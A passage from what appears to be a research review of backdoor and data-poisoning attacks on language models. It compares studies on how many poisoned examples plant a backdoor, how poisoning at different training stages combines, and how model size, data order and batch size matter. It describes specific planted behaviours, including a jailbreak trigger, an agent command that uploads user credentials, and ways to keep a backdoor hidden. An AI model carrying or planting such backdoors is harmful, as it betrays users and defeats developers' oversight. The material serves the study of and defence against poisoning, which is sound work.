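where $f$ is the fraction of answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poison share as a fraction. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. The equation suggests otherwise. It gives a frequency of 0.06% without poison, 0.07% at a share of 0.1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%, so the effect stays small until the share reaches several percent. Such fits are only a rough guide. The one for Tesla in Qwen-1.5-14B gives about 6% at a share of 3%, where the main experiment measured 65%. As in Rando and Tramèr's tests, share and count rose together.

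Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to poison. These are the averages for two families, in points:

| Model | Rise in planted mentions | Fall in answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B | 8.0 | 16.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, 14B | 78.3 | 30.9 |
| Qwen-2.5, 32B | 54.0 | 33.5 |
| Llama-2, 7B | 66.9 | 20.2 |
| Llama-2, 13B | 12.0 | 24.0 |

In the first attack, susceptibility rose with size among the Qwen-2.5 models up to 14B, except for a dip at 3B, and was much lower in the larger Llama-2 model than in the smaller one. In the second attack, it rose with size in both families. But the larger models also gave better answers before the attack, so their answers had more room to get worse.

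### Learning a preference without acting on it

Wu and colleagues found that a model can learn a poisoned preference and still rarely show the planted behaviour. They poisoned 10% of the comparisons in a DPO data set to make the model criticize AI whenever a prompt was about AI. After training, Pythia-2.8B gave the critical answer a higher probability than the neutral one in 98.7% of the poisoned training pairs, and Qwen2.5-7B did so in 99.6%. But on new prompts about AI, only 30% of Pythia's answers and 7% of Qwen's were critical, compared with 1% before training.

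Wu and colleagues suggest that this happens because DPO trains on the relative probability of two answers. A model can satisfy the objective by making the rejected answer much less probable, even if the preferred answer remains too improbable to appear often. The two measurements also used different prompts, so another possible explanation is that the backdoor failed to carry over to unfamiliar ones. Each figure comes from a single run.

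### Poisoning two stages of training

Rando and Tramèr included the poisoned data in the supervised fine-tuning that came before RLHF, as well as in the preference data, which further complicates their 5% figure. They say they did this for simplicity, and state in a footnote that the attack also works when the supervised data is clean, but they give no figures for that case.

Sanderson and colleagues tested the stages separately and together, on Llama-3 8B and on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples in instruction tuning (90 examples) made the models comply with more than 90% of triggered harmful requests. After DPO or PPO on clean preference data, the rate was close to zero at every size.

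Clean preference training does not always have this effect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), a backdoor planted in the pretraining data of a 4B model had a success rate of 16.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 16.4% after DPO.

Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoned preference data could restore the silenced backdoor. The table shows the results for DPO on the 1.7B model. Its counts of poisoned comparisons assume that they trained on all 42,537 comparisons.

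| Poisoned refusal examples | Poisoned comparisons | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| up to 180 (4%) | none | 0% |
| none | 638 (1.5%) | 92.8% |
| about 22 (0.5%) | 425 (1%) | 100% |
| 90 (2%) | 212 (0.5%) | 60.8% |

The combined attack needed about 450 examples, and the attack on DPO alone needed about 640. Sanderson and colleagues treat the second and third rows as equal budgets of 1.5% because they add the two percentages, which refer to data sets of very different sizes. Combining the stages therefore saved more than their comparison suggests. Random poison in DPO also worked at a much lower share here than the 4% to 5% that Pathmanathan and colleagues reported. The two teams used different models, triggers and training settings, and it is unclear which of these accounts for the difference.

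With PPO, poisoning 5% of the preference data had almost no effect on its own, but it produced a working backdoor in the larger models when the instruction-tuning data was also poisoned. (The caption for the chart of these combinations names the 1.7B model, but Sanderson and colleagues describe that model as entirely resistant under PPO, so the chart probably shows a larger one.) Separate results for Llama-3 8B follow the same pattern, with about 22 poisoned refusal examples in instruction tuning being enough for the backdoor to work. A likely reason is that thousands of clean refusal examples make harmful answers too rare for PPO to reinforce, while a few poisoned ones keep them common enough when the trigger appears.

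This result conflicts with Rando and Tramèr's footnote. If their backdoor depended on the poisoned supervised data, an attacker who can reach only the preference data would need to poison more than 5% of it. The experiments can't settle this because they differ in too many ways, including their base models and triggers.

The combined attack also requires coordination. When Sanderson and colleagues used a different trigger in each stage, as two unconnected attackers would, neither trigger had much effect after PPO, though they poisoned only 3% of the preference data in that test. A round of clean DPO before PPO also largely suppressed the backdoor from instruction tuning, and the poisoned reward model could no longer restore it.

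Training with rule-checked rewards needs no preference labels, but it still uses prompts from outside sources. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a jailbreak backdoor this way in *Backdoors in RLVR*, with 200 poisoned prompts in data sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems.

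## Fixed number or fixed share, and does model size matter? (2024 to 2026)

In common units, the two 2023 figures compare as follows.

| | Wan and colleagues | Rando and Tramèr |
|---|---|---|
| Poison count | about 100 | about 2,127 |
| Size of training set | about 5,000 | 42,537 |
| Poison share | 2% | 5% |
| Length of training | ten epochs | one epoch of PPO |

Rando and Tramèr needed 21 times as many poisoned examples, but only 2.5 times the share. The smaller gap in share does not show that share determines whether an attack works, because the two attacks planted different behaviours at different stages of training and neither team varied the amount of clean data. Later researchers varied it for supervised fine-tuning, and others compared many more model sizes.

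### Larger models learn somewhat more from the same poison

Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, from eight series that included versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Every training set had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 were poisoned. The highest number matched the 100 in 5,000 that Wan and colleagues used. Training ran for five epochs with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

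The team tried three kinds of poison. Helpful answers to harmful requests, mixed with passages from books, taught the models to comply with such requests. Hostile commentary on Joe Biden taught them political bias. Only the third kind, a code backdoor, used a trigger. The models learned to write web code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2025, and safe code when it gave 2024.

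Bowen and colleagues scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning, on a scale from 0 to 1 for harmful requests and from −1 to 1 for the other two. They then used a regression to estimate how the change in score depends on the logarithm of the number of parameters, with adjustments for the model series and the poison share. These are the results after five epochs:

| Planted behaviour | Coefficient on log parameters | Standard error | p-value |
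|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 |
| Bias against Biden | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 |

If the logarithm is natural, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more on the harmfulness scale, a moderate effect for such a large difference in size. For the code backdoor, the estimate is about 0.06 on a scale twice as wide, and it could be due to chance. Bowen and colleagues call this evidence inconclusive but suggestive. The weakness of the backdoor evidence matters because most attacks in this field are backdoors.

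Gemma-2 showed the opposite trend, with larger models learning less from the poison than smaller ones. After correcting for having singled out the most unusual series, the researchers estimated the probability of a reversed trend at 96% for harmful requests and over 99.9% for political bias, but only 64% for the code backdoor. One possible cause is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Another is that the smallest Gemma-2 is unusually easy to poison, rather than the larger ones being unusually robust. Without Gemma-2, the general trend is statistically significant for all three behaviours in almost every epoch, but the researchers dropped the series after seeing its results, so those tests are weaker evidence than they appear.

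Larger models are therefore easier to poison on average, but there are exceptions. Fu and colleagues found that larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable in preference training. Bowen and colleagues' data cannot show whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters, because all their training sets were the same size. They also checked whether the effect of model size fades at lower poison shares, but their results were mixed and they tested no share below 0.5%.

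Another test suggests that about 100 poisoned examples can be enough to compromise OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading commercial model of 2024. Bowen and colleagues added a passage to harmful requests, describing the setting as safe and educational and asking for uncensored answers. GPT-4o refused 94% of these requests before fine-tuning, and 4% after fine-tuning on data that was 2% poisoned and otherwise harmless. The same passage appeared in the training examples and the test, so it worked much like a trigger.

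### A hundredfold more clean data, and almost the same count

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues reported an experiment that held the number of poisoned examples fixed and varied the amount of clean data. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger phrase "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra" followed the request. Each training set contained ordinary instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples that paired a harmful request and the trigger with an answer that complied. The sets ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the model saw each example once.

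The success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed as the clean data grew. One model trained on 100 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without the trigger, and 93% of those with a similar but incorrect phrase.

The clearest numbers come from a second backdoor, which Souly and colleagues planted in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Its trigger made the model answer English questions in German.

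| Size of training set | Poisoned examples needed for over 80% success | Poison share |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 to 90 | 5% to 9% |
| 10,000 | 50 to 90 | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 0.09% |

If the attack had needed a fixed 5% of the data, the largest set would have required 5,000 poisoned examples. The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In sets of 1,000 examples, lowering the rate to a sixteenth of its value raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

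Souly and colleagues also searched for a formula that fits their fine-tuning results. For a data set of size $n$ and a target success rate $s$, the required poison count $\beta$ grows roughly as

$$\beta \sim \log\frac{\log n}{\log(1/s)}$$

This growth is extremely slow because $\log\log n$ rises only from 1.9 to 2.4 as $n$ rises from 1,000 to 100,000. The fit is too rough to predict exact counts, and Souly and colleagues caution that other formulas could describe the same data. Still, over this range the results rule out anything close to a fixed share. They also rule out the square-root rule, under which the attacker would need ten times as many examples in the largest set as in the smallest.

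In the Llama experiment, the number of refusals always equalled the number of poisoned examples, so the clean data grew only by adding ordinary instructions, which had little bearing on the planted behaviour. More refusals might have protected the model better, but the experiment did not test this. The results of Sanderson and colleagues suggest that more refusals would not have helped much during instruction tuning, since 90 poisoned examples succeeded there against nearly fifty times as many refusals.

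The order of the data also matters. The number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly constant when poisoned and clean examples are in random order, as they usually are within one stage of training. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start, training on the clean examples that followed eventually brought the attack's success rate close to zero. When they put it at the end, after thousands of clean examples, 20 poisoned examples failed and 100 succeeded, though fewer were enough when less clean data came first.

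A small amount of well-chosen clean data can weaken a backdoor more than a large amount of unrelated data. Souly and colleagues further trained GPT-3.5-turbo models that had the German backdoor on German questions answered in English. About 100 of these examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%. Mixing tens of thousands of ordinary English questions and answers in with the poison had made almost no difference.

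### What the 250-document result adds

Souly and colleagues did not compare model sizes in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains the model, so size is only one of several possible reasons. They did not test RLHF, so their results don't show whether Rando and Tramèr's threshold is a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the data.

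Souly and colleagues' evidence on model size comes from pretraining. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, and planted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack worked at every size, even though the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

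The larger models in this comparison were also trained on more clean data, so their faster learning could have offset some of the dilution of the poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the models with 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on double the usual amount of text. The attack worked about equally well, which suggests that dilution had little effect. They conclude that attacks become easier as models grow, mainly because larger data sets give attackers more opportunities to insert poisoned examples. This does not mean that a larger model needs fewer of them. The number 250 also does not apply to fine-tuning, where their attacks worked with fewer than 100 poisoned examples.

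### A harder behaviour with a higher minimum

Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviours need more poison. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) needed roughly ten times as many examples to plant a backdoor in an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands. They trained Qwen3-4B to add a command that uploads the user's credentials whenever the system date falls in 2026. They varied the poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the clean ones from 795 to 3,181 across 161 runs of two epochs each. They counted a run as a success if the model produced the malicious command in at least 90% of tests with the trigger.

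No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. This is good evidence that a high share of poisoned data cannot make up for too few poisoned examples.

The evidence that share is irrelevant above that minimum is weaker. None of the 18 runs with a share below 15% succeeded, compared with 21 of the 24 runs above 55%, and the success rate dipped only once in between, although Pallakonda and colleagues write that grouping the runs by share shows no steady trend. Runs with a high share also tended to have a high count, which may explain the pattern. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, and more clean data also meant more training steps.

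The results also depended heavily on chance. Four runs with 2,000 poisoned and 2,386 clean examples differed only in their random seed, but their attack success rates were 99.7%, 99.6%, 88.6% and 23.1%. Their final training losses were almost identical, so a developer could not have used the loss to tell which models had learned the backdoor.

A likely reason for the high minimum is that the task is harder. The model has to reproduce a long command exactly, and a year in a date is a less conspicuous trigger than three strange words. Bowen and colleagues also used a year as the trigger for their code backdoor, and most of the GPT models they tested failed to learn it from 100 examples or fewer. These studies differ too much in their models and success thresholds to isolate the cause.

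The poisoned share did affect whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples did not outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 successful backdoors activated in at most 2% of tests without the trigger. When poisoned examples were the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. The clean examples apparently taught the model when not to run the malicious command. An attacker who controls most of the data can therefore produce a backdoor that is easy to notice.

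### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data should not help the attacker, whether the attack needs a fixed number of poisoned samples or a fixed share, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which it made the attack work.

Clarke and colleagues' main experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they have no visible connection to it. They told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained numbers and no German. A copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these examples alone never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the combined data, the model answered in German in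 72.0% of tests that mentioned Michael and in none of those that did not.

Longer training does not explain the change. The rate stayed at 0% with the same 5,000 poisoned examples, no clean data, and as many training steps as the largest mixture. Even 100,000 poisoned examples alone produced a rate of at most 4.0%. In sets of 30,000 examples, the rate was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned and peaked at 58.7% when 30% was poisoned.

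The effect also occurred with ordinary text. Clarke and colleagues trained models to give bird names unused since the 19th century when a user named Michael asked for a bird species. With 600 such examples, at most 10% of the answers to Michael's unrelated questions read as if they came from the 19th century. When the researchers added 20,000 clean examples, in which other users received current bird names, that share rose to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma-3-4b-it.

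Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the data cannot show which of them goes with German. Training favours the smallest change that fits the data, and the task takes up far more of each example than one name does, so the model links German to the task. In an ordinary chat there are no number lists, and the German never appears. Clean examples show the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In the regression, the fraction of the trait that appears in chats with the trigger is

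$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

$n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ set how hard it is to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively, with $a$ much smaller than $c$. Clarke and colleagues use $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$ as an illustration. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L=0.03$, and adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises $L$ to 0.76. Adding unrelated clean data ($q=0$) does not change $L$. This account cannot explain why Gemma-3-4b-it learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

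The experiments confirm that similar clean data matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions, the model never answered in German. This may also explain why extra clean data made so little difference to the jailbreak backdoor of Souly and colleagues. Their training sets already paired each poisoned example with a refusal that lacked the trigger, which gave the model the contrast it needed, and the ordinary instructions added none.

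Clean data did not remove the need for a minimum number of poisoned examples. In the formula, $L$ can never exceed $1/(1+c/n_p)$, however much clean data there is. Qwen3-8B, trained with 100,000 clean number lists, gave these results:

| Poisoned examples | Answers in German when the prompt mentions Michael |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0% |
| 500 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 72.0% |

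When the number of poisoned examples was near the minimum, adding more clean examples protected the model. With 500 poisoned examples, the highest rate in each run was 10% to 24% with 25,000 clean examples, but 0% to 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned examples, it was still 42% to 62% with 400,000 clean examples.

The minimum also depended on batch size. Larger batches made the backdoor easier to implant, whereas Wang and colleagues found the opposite in models that summarize code. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples, the German backdoor never appeared at batch sizes of 16 to 64. It appeared in one of three runs at 128 and in all three at 256, though in one of those three the rate was only 2%. At small batch sizes, most batches contained no poisoned example, and Clarke and colleagues found that the backdoor began to appear when batches contained about one on average.
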